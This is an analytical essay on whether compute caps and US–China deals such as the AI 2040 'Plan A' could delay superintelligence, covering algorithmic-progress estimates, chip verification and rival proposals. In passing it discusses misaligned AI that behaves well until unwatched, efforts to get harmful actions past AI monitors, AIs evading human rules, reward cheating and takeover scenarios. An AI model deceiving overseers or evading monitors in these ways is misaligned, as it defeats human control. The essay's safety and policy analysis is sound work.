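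The forecast combines a reconstruction of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute since 2018 with the company's own projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. It assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI has more progress left to make when compute growth slows. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

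These estimates are for an expected commercial slowdown, in which a company can no longer expand its spending as fast as before. A treaty could slow compute growth earlier and much more sharply, or could fail to bind everyone, so the estimated dates do not apply to a treaty, although the formula may.

The dates also depend on the seven-month doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a one-month horizon. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach that horizon by early 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay it.

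### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. In their main model, adding researchers, human or AI, does not speed up this progress, so the model cannot produce an intelligence explosion driven by software. They acknowledge this and say their forecast applies only until such an explosion begins.

They also sketch a version that includes human researchers, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small only because a human workforce grows slowly. This version gives labour twice the weight of compute in the search for better algorithms. If governments cut the growth of compute from fourfold to twofold a year while AI systems increased the effective research workforce tenfold a year,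 then with the same weights the horizon would grow about 12% faster than before the limit. Sceptics who think that the need to run experiments limits the pace of research would reject those weights.

The main model fits poorly with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. In the model's formula, capability can grow twice as fast only if compute does too. The finding does not refute the formula, because experimental compute might have grown faster, but METR mainly credited AI assistance for the speedup.

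Whitfill and colleagues inferred a constant γ from steady growth, but that steadiness is also in doubt. The research institute Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length improve about two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, and found no acceleration on the fourth. The faster improvement coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and of compute for running models, neither of which appears separately in the formula.

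### Algorithmic progress under a compute cap

If a treaty stopped all growth in compute, the delay would depend on how much algorithms could improve using a fixed amount of compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of a widely used estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times more efficient each year. Ho and colleagues concluded that better algorithms mostly saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. If so, a developer who could train only small models would benefit from new methods as much as anyone else.

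Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well as before. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. With estimates from other research added, the total reduction at small scale was still less than a factor of 100.

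Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, a design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the transformer's advantage is about 350-fold. In their reconstruction, the switch to transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

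An improvement of this kind becomes more valuable as compute grows, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using old ones on larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. The transformers' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a simpler transformer. This suggests that a treaty limiting compute could also slow algorithmic progress substantially. But that conclusion relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything developers have invented since 2023.

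*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to show what is at stake:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Under the usual formula, A × T, raising A to 1,000 would raise capability tenfold, but here it has no effect until T rises too. A cap on training compute would then prevent better algorithms from raising capability.

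The same work offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they kept scaling up. Under a cap, they would instead look for methods that work best at the permitted scale. Data from a period of rapid growth cannot be used to estimate how many such methods they would find.

Export controls restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, yet it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes DeepSeek's success to better algorithms but notes that the most important ones work best at scale. In Josephson's tests, three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute a small model needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson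 expects limits on hardware to slow progress but not halt it.

A cap could also stop researchers from discovering improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of them would still have been possible under a very strict cap of either eight H100s (a widely used AI chip) or the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no compute because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers may need many chips at once to test them.

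Barnett's figures count only the experiments in the papers that introduced each improvement, so they omit failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. Among improvements that need substantial compute, the amount required has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow discovery.

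The history of the transformer suggests that both Barnett and Gundlach et al. can be right. Its inventors used a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so even a severe cap would not have prevented their experiments. But most of the benefit came from training far larger models, which a cap would have prevented. A treaty that limits large training runs may therefore restrict the use of new ideas more than their discovery.

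### Why a fixed cap permits better systems each year

A cap limits computation but not algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer who stays at the cap can train a model that would have needed three times the permitted compute a year earlier. Estimates of how quickly a cap would lose its effect vary widely.

| Progress while compute is frozen | Gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
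|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, close to the 2012–2023 estimate | 3x | 243x | 59,000x | 6 years |
| 1.5-fold a year, roughly the upper limit of Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale gains | 1.5x | 8x | 58x | 17 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model | 2.3x | 7x | 14x | almost 800 years |
| Software-driven intelligence explosion | 13x | – | – | 1.5 years |

The calculation for Whitfill and colleagues' model starts from their estimate that algorithms now improve 3.5-fold a year, and it sets β at 1. Progress then slows because ideas get harder to find and no compute is added to compensate. The figures for the intelligence explosion use Chan and colleagues' values.

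Without a freeze, compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency growing threefold would together produce a thousandfold gain in less than three years. Freezing compute would delay that gain by about three and a half years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and by about 14 years at the slower rate. In an explosion driven by software, a freeze would cause hardly any delay.

The threefold rate is probably too high for a world with a freeze, because developers achieved it while their compute was growing rapidly. The 800-year figure understates what research could achieve, because it leaves out the effect of additional or better researchers. If people still did most of the research, a freeze might well delay a thousandfold gain by a decade. Once AI can do the research, this evidence does not rule out an intelligence explosion, and governments could not rely on a compute freeze alone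 to prevent one.

To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. Suppose they began with a limit of 10^24 operations per training run, which 100 H100s at full speed could perform in about four months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^19 operations after ten years. A single H100 could do that in five hours, and it is less than half the computation that Barnett attributes to the transformer's original experiments. Inspectors who might find 100 chips running for months would have little hope of finding one chip running for an afternoon. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold each year, 100 chips would still need two days to reach the limit after ten years.

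A slowdown requires less tightening than a halt. If algorithms improved threefold a year and overseers wanted effective compute to grow by only 50% a year, they would halve the cap annually. But the rate of algorithmic progress is hard to know. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If overseers halved the cap each year because they believed progress was threefold, and it was actually tenfold, effective compute would grow fivefold a year.

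The delay also depends on which compute the cap covers. If a treaty froze the size of training runs but let compute for experiments grow as before, those experiments would keep producing better algorithms, which would make the permitted runs more effective. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon would still grow at about half its former rate. A limit on all chips would also slow the experiments.

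Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for that run, although these models need more computation each time someone uses them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress. A cap on only the main training run would not have limited this gain. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks, to manage algorithmic progress.

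## How Plan A would spread the transition over ten years

A cap on compute might not stop an intelligence explosion driven by better software, so Plan A, the deal in *AI 2040*, restricts AI research. The world's stock of chips keeps growing, but the deal limits how much companies can use AI to speed up AI research, and companies can build more capable systems only as fast as the United States and China allow.

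The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and also tries to predict what would happen if governments adopted it. The group wrote a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, how they would succeed. But in a story, readers can't always tell what the group wants from what it expects, as Daniel Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours. He said readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction.

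The dates below come from that interview and from a Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

| Period | Events in the scenario | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make the deal and stop training new models for about six months | A short halt while technicians install monitoring equipment |
| 2030–2035 | AI slowly approaches the level of top human experts | The ban on rapid automated research, and restraint of algorithmic progress |
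| 2035–2039 | AI stays at that level | Waiting for evidence that more capable AI would be safe |
| 2040 | Governments transfer some authority to AI, and superintelligence follows | – |

The Plan A scenario contains two halts, with about five years of slow progress between them, though Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a pause of a couple of years. Without the deal, AI would match top experts in 2030 and become superintelligent soon afterwards. So roughly half of the ten-year delay comes from reaching expert level more slowly, and half from halting there. The transition time is also about five years, if AI becomes able to automate AI research at around the time it matches top experts.

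### The choice in 2029

In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026. AI agents improve and the companies that build them grow richer, but people still have to manage the agents. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 US election, and the new president takes office when the full automation of AI research is about a year away.

The president could do nothing and let the companies race, which the group calls Plan D. Under Plan C, the government adds safety rules that delay the companies by only a few months, so that the US stays ahead of China. Plan B combines such rules with sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S forbids creating new AI systems but lets people keep using existing ones. In the group's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the US won't let China check whether the US is complying.

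In Plan A, the US accepts such checks. Both countries stop training new models in 2029, while companies keep serving customers with their existing models.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would now change this part of the scenario so that the US regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. One reason is that China would take the offer more seriously from a government that had already restricted its own companies. Another is that, in his median forecast, companies fully automate AI research before 2029, so a deal signed that year could come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion.

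### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarises the deal in four principles, the first of which is to buy time. Governments would ban rapid, automated AI research, while companies would keep improving AI at roughly the pace of the past two decades.

The second is research transparency. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the designs, training methods and alignment techniques they use. Customers' conversations with finished models stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms control deal, and transparency as a way to identify dangerous kinds of research and then stop them.

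The third principle, wide diffusion, follows largely from the first two. During an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead of its rivals could gain an overwhelming advantage. If progress is slow and everyone publishes, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up. The fourth principle is reversibility, which means that if the deal collapses, the countries destroy the chips they have added since signing it.

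Transparency about AI development affects how well people use the extra time. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the US and China begin by agreeing in principle to a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, Kokotajlo says, the players limited compute without finding out what developers did with it. They had to set the limits so low that few researchers could work with advanced AI, and alignment made little progress. A later US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises mostly reflect the participants' beliefs, but they illustrate how a slowdown could last for years and achieve little.

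Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He argued for full transparency because he did not trust the auditors, though he thinks it is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

### Finding the chips and monitoring their use

These rules would do little if either country could train AI in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would gain control of the chips. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. The governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments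 could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each government would move these chips to licensed data centres that the other may inspect.

The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are computing. They can't rely on the operator's word, or on the chips' own reports if the other country made the chips. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an approach in which the operator declares each job and the other side checks the declaration with its own devices, which technicians can add to existing data centres.

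*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes one such device. It sits on every cable carrying data into or out of the data centre and computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. An auditor can later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which go to a secure facility for checking. If the operator handed over false data, the fingerprints would not match. Inspectors could also measure power use, interview staff and protect whistleblowers, so a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once.

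This technology isn't ready. In 2026 IFP, a US think tank, was still recommending that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. The contributor to the scenario thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years, and Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would take six to eighteen months. He estimates that the equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments could start without it by sending people to confirm that the chips are switched off, but nobody could use AI on those chips in the meantime.

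Inspectors would also have to monitor the data centres that serve customers. Otherwise a company could evade the ban that produces most of the early delay by using millions of finished models as AI researchers. The plan tries to reduce this risk by making publicly released models bad at AI research, but someone would still have to monitor how people use them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A would let governments read almost everything. The plan caps computing power at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for services that never store users' data, and at 100 billion for services that may store everything. If both caps were reached, fully private services would have about a millionth of the total. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. One of the scenario's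 authors replied that Plan A would still work acceptably with far more private computing and without that ban, and that surveillance would be worse if countries raced. A harder objection to answer, also from the critique, is that the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop governments from dropping the privacy rules.

### Raising the ceiling together

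In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek resume training more capable models in the monitored data centres. Each country regulates its own companies, but the US and China set a common ceiling on capability and raise it together. Other countries join a body called the Consortium, which gives them access to the resulting AI.

The Consortium tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs and as little as possible from new algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that a bigger version of a familiar design is only slightly more dangerous, whereas the methods people use to understand and control AI may not work on a new design. The growing supply of chips could also make up for even a tenfold safety tax within a year or two. But this approach creates a compute overhang, a stock of chips that would speed up progress if the deal collapsed.

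Most of the five-year delay has to come from preventing an intelligence explosion and from a ceiling that keeps companies from using all the compute they have, because slowing algorithmic progress would add only about a year. At the growth rates used above for a world without limits, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes just under three years. If the Consortium halved algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take just under four.

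Algorithmic progress is also hard to restrain, because ideas are easy to copy and Plan A requires companies to publish them. The Plan A scenario predicts that publication would weaken the incentive to look for new methods, since a company couldn't keep its discoveries to itself. Critics reply that AI has advanced even when research was published. Google published the transformer, and much of the field's earlier progress was public too. A company could still profit from being first to use a method that it had to share.

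If someone published a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers, monitoring large data centres would no longer help. The authors think such leaps are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency depended on large scale, which gives this view some tentative support. Smaller improvements could also cause trouble, because regulators may not recognise them. A company might release training data that it says will make a model more pleasant to use, but that also makes the model slightly smarter in ways standard tests miss. A few years of such improvements could raise capability well above the agreed ceiling.

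### The halt at expert level

By about 2035 in the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in essentially every profession and is faster and cheaper. The countries then stop making it more capable, although companies may run more copies.

They stop at this level because people can still supervise such systems. A human expert can usually judge another expert's work, but may be unable to judge a superintelligence's. From here on, the delay comes from waiting for safety evidence. This evidence takes time to collect because a misaligned AI may understand its situation and behave well until it no longer has to, in which case ordinary testing would not reveal the misalignment.

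In the plan Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, researchers would start by assuming that their AI workforce can't be trusted. Several AIs from other companies would watch each system, while teams of people and AIs would try to get harmful actions past these monitors and strengthen the monitors whenever an attempt succeeded. The models would reason in readable text. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' external connections would be so slow that stealing a copy of a model over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices as they left.

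With these protections in place, researchers study how training produces a model's goals. For example, they might find that some programming exercises can be solved only by cheating, remove those exercises from the training data, and check whether the next model is more honest. They could also redesign models so that people can follow more of their reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks a few years of such work could produce AI that is honest as far as anyone can tell. Even then, nobody could be sure how it would behave in untested situations.

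The companies would then use enormous numbers of these systems to work on a more reliable solution, with each generation of AI helping to check the next. The solution might involve developing new mathematics for proving facts about an AI's behaviour, or replacing today's neural networks with designs that people can understand.

Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs that think a hundred times as fast as people. In a five-year halt, each would have 500 years of thinking time, and together they would do 500 billion years of work. That is far more than the hundreds or thousands of years that solving alignment might take at human speed. But the total isn't a good guide to progress, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and human checks take time no matter how many researchers there are.

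The most doubtful step is moving from AI that people merely control to AI that honestly helps them. Kokotajlo says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, expect the plan to fail before then because officials would approve AI that only seemed aligned. He thinks such a mistake is the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in its early years, when regulators would have little experience. Even if governments adopted the plan, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

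If the research does not succeed by 2040, the countries can extend the halt.

### Handing over authority

In the scenario, the evidence is good enough by about 2040 for governments to give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten calls these the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy, but if one of them tried to launch a nuclear strike as part of a coup, the AI would refuse.

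This transfer is supposed to remove the main reason for hurrying. Until then, every year of waiting carries a risk that people will break the deal or start a war. Once trustworthy AI can prevent that, the world can wait much longer for superintelligence, which requires stronger evidence of alignment than expert-level AI does. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was aligned, people should give them that time.

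According to the contributor, superintelligence nevertheless arrives soon after the transfer because that makes a better story. The 2040 date is therefore partly a literary choice, and the plan's logic determines the order of events much more firmly than the year.

### Why neither race nor wait fifty years

Plan A rejects racing on the grounds that a few months probably wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe. Developers would probably have to stop several times, for example to retrain a model with a different design, and these interruptions would add up. Racing developers might also be unable to give up any time or performance for safety. Even if a company did align its AI, the few people in charge of it could end up controlling the world.

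Waiting fifty years has its own risks. The contributor mainly worries that the agreement would not last. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A covert project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also build dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let a university train an AI that now requires a data centre the size of a city, and inspectors could not monitor every university. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help to prevent.

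Only the estimate for covert projects points to a period of roughly ten years. The other reasons are also compatible with waiting two or three decades. The estimate is uncertain, and *additional research for plan a* acknowledges that many team members had different intuitions about it. Kokotajlo says he might prefer something closer to a shutdown if he became convinced that countries could keep a stable agreement for decades. Overall, the reasons are good grounds for not waiting indefinitely, but much weaker grounds for building superintelligence in 2040 rather than 2050.

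### Who decides when to proceed

The delay also depends on how governments decide what to allow, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A leaves this out. It cites an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while it is in use. This would be very valuable, but regulators rely on testing models before release, and those tests reveal little about a model that keeps changing. Chinese regulators want to allow the research and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the US.

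In the scenario, a practice generally becomes illegal when most countries consider it unsafe, with powerful countries counting for more. The critic objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure for settling disputes that is meant to depend less on which country is stronger. Plan A gives each country the means to destroy much of the other's computing power but no procedure for resolving disagreements before either uses them. Governments might refuse to sign, and if they signed, nothing would ensure that their bargains were wise.

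One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose. He thought transparency combined with case-by-case bargaining would already be a significant improvement on the present, and he offered to adopt a better system if someone designed one. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other planned together continuously. He hopes technical experts would gradually take over more of the decisions.

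The critic still objected that experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Each government would also worry that the other might use a supposed AI danger as a pretext for wrecking its economy.

The reply is a fair defence of Plan A against having no deal, but it does not explain how the ceiling would rise. The delay could change by years depending on which rule applies when the countries disagree. In the continual-learning case, the research is legal until the US obtains a ban, so a government can speed up AI development by refusing to agree to one. If raising the ceiling or trying a new method instead required the consent of both countries, either government could slow development by refusing, and the transition might take much longer than ten years.

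### Whether expert-level AI would stay at expert level

Some readers doubt that the halt is possible. They argue that the world could not have millions of AI systems as good as the best human scientists for years without producing superintelligence. One of them would expect superintelligence within a few years of Plan A's start.

Plan A responds that AI does not become more capable just because many copies of it exist. Someone has to do the research and train the new system, and under the deal both happen in monitored data centres. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and it would struggle to use legal AI systems for research without attracting attention. Plan A puts the chance that such a project would secretly reach expert level before 2040 at around 10%.

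If the monitoring works, this answers the claim that superintelligence would emerge from research that is still legal. The critic's deeper worry is that the monitoring would fail, because a million AI geniuses would find ways around any rules people made for them, especially if other AIs did most of the monitoring.

A small failure of monitoring could matter a great deal. If a billion expert-level AIs were at work and one in ten thousand secretly did AI research, that would be 100,000 researchers, far more than the leading AI companies employ today. Inspectors could stop them by watching the chips if the research needed large experiments, but the halt could fail if better ideas and small tests were enough.

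## Shorter and longer slowdowns

Plan A requires the United States and China to cooperate for at least a decade. A single company or government could slow AI without waiting for this cooperation, but not for as long. Other researchers want countries to stop developing more capable AI, possibly for decades.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks the options by how much political will they need. He wrote this nine months before *AI 2040*, which he helped write, came out. The two sets of plans use the same letters but differ in detail.

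In Greenblatt's Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on a controlled transition with heavy investment in safety. In his Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In his Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on preventing misalignment. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that cares little about misalignment and gives the team limited compute. In Plan E, almost nobody tries to prevent misalignment.

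Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans also differ in how hard people try, so the gap doesn't measure the value of ten years of delay alone. Greenblatt estimates that a hundredfold increase in alignment work would cut the risk by a third or a half, which would only bring 75% down to between 38% and 50%. The rest of the drop would have to come from other things, such as companies accepting a large safety tax. Given how likely each plan is, Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

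### Spending a company's lead

Under Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company works on misalignment until its lead runs out, then hands the remaining work to AI, a handover he warns could be "janky". *AI 2027* contains a fictional version of such a slowdown. In one of its two endings, the leading company, OpenBrain, races on. In the other, it learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts the model down, which delays superintelligence by months. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls this ending a hard reset and says it was meant only to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

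OpenBrain has time for a reset because it dominates the American industry. By the start of 2026, several real companies were competing for the lead, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two rivals only a month behind. A one-month lead would be too short for Greenblatt's Plan C. A large training run now takes three months or more, so at that speed OpenBrain could not replace Agent-4 with a more safely trained model before a rival overtook it.

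The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a pause of one month. Progress in an intelligence explosion could be so fast that even a short pause would give people a chance to examine a system before a very different one replaced it. But the pause would delay superintelligence by only a month.

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the pause, which may do no good if a less careful rival takes the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

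### Slowing down one country

A government can restrain all its companies at once, so none has to fear losing to a domestic rival, but they could still lose to foreign companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

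The Chinese company would need those six months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. It would still have to develop superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say it is unclear how long that would take.

Kokotajlo thinks an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American ones. He told 80,000 Hours that they can see which American bets pay off, such as Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents, and can train their own models on the output of American ones. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have penetrated the American companies, though he acknowledges that little about this is public. If he is right, the present gap is a poor guide to how fast China would advance without American companies to follow. Chinese companies might match the last American model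 in six months and then slow down.

This is part of Kokotajlo's case for regulating AI in the US first and then inviting China to match the rules. He was responding to a criticism by Richard Ngo, who had helped improve Plan A while the group was writing it. Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario conceded too much by assuming that the US would not regulate AI until China did the same. Many Americans already want strict rules regardless of what other countries do. A deal with verification would be necessary only if China raced ahead.

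The first rule Kokotajlo suggests would limit how companies use their compute. He guesses that leading developers now use about half of it for research and training. The rule would require them to use 80% to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training. Inspectors would only need to find out what kind of work a data centre was doing. Customers would probably pay slightly less for AI. He thinks progress might slow by 25% or 50%, but he calls the idea tentative and has not worked out the details.

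The effect would probably fade. Going from 50% to 20% leaves a company with two fifths of its former research compute. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, it regains its former research compute in about eight months. Its research compute then stays eight months behind where it would have been without the rule, so its progress should never fall much more than eight months behind. An eight-month delay is a slowdown of 25–50% over the first year or two, as Kokotajlo guesses, but much less over a decade. To keep progress slow, the government would have to keep lowering the permitted share or limit the growth of compute as well.

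Greenblatt's Plan B requires one to three years. If China is only six months behind, the US could hardly get that much time without slowing China too. In the Plan B described in *AI 2040*, the US does this by sabotage. The alternative is for both countries to stop together. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a joint halt would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. A developer outside both countries might find it harder to make progress without new American or Chinese models to learn from.

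### A halt with no fixed end

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the US and China, that would prevent anyone in any country from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The two countries would initially be the only members of the executive council governing the agreement, and could add others. People could keep using existing AI.

The agreement limits the computation that goes into training a model:

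- Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Smaller runs would be free of both requirements.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so even a new model trained with a third as many would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

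Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so an owner could easily break the monitoring rule, but they would need about two years to reach 10^24, the legal limit for training a model. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for them.

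A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues fear sudden leaps more than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of algorithmic progress. Another such leap might come with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach that needs far less compute than today's methods.

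Governments have less experience restricting research than counting objects, though they have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the AI research it would cover. Officials could interview these people, and whistleblowers could report violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. The ban would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and other countries could eventually act to disrupt its AI project.

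The halt would end when certain conditions were met, rather than on a set date. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest that researchers should first have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and that experts should agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

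Some of these conditions could be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers would have no models more capable than those they already had, and success with these may not persuade people that the same methods would work on a superintelligence. If two governments disagreed about the evidence, they could also prolong the halt indefinitely or end it early. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to decide whether a covert project has become more dangerous than abandoning the agreement.

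The proposal also depends on acting early. It mainly controls training, which would be enough only if nobody had yet trained a model that was dangerous to run. Once AI can automate much of AI research, governments must also control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. They judged in 2025 that their agreement would work if countries adopted it then. AI has since taken over a growing share of research at Anthropic, so a halt that began now would probably need some of those additional controls.

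### Restricting chips and letting algorithms improve

The AI Futures Project's own shutdown option, Plan S, has much in common with this agreement. The group's short scenario for Plan S doesn't describe when or how the halt ends. One of its authors said they included it because it was a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

A collaborator from Lightcone, whose staff spent months working on *AI 2040*, would prefer either a version of Plan S that aims for more than 25 years or a compromise called Plan A*. Plan A* keeps much of Plan A but reverses its main restriction. Governments would allow algorithms to improve but severely limit the supply of chips instead of letting the stock grow. The collaborator thinks this alone would buy 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

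The estimate is plausible only if people continue to do most of the research. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might then take 6 to 17 years on a fixed stock of chips. In an intelligence explosion driven by software, the same gain could take a year and a half, so Plan A* would have to ban automated research or remove many existing chips.

Tom Davidson has made a similar suggestion because he worries about the compute overhang that Plan A creates. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan. He still prefers Plan A because, if a deal collapses, countries can destroy new data centres but can't erase knowledge of new algorithms.

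A participant in an online discussion of Plan A went further and asked why governments would not dismantle the chip industry. Governments could destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make advanced chips and the lithography machines in those factories, then disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The participant estimated that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Scher and colleagues think it could take a country a decade or more. They chose to leave the industry in place because they wanted an agreement that governments might accept and that would let people keep using today's AI.

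Most of the delay from dismantling the industry would come after enforcement ended. This is an advantage over the other proposals, which delay development only while governments enforce them. If the agreement collapsed in its third year, countries would still have to rebuild the factories before they could race, and they could use that time to negotiate again.

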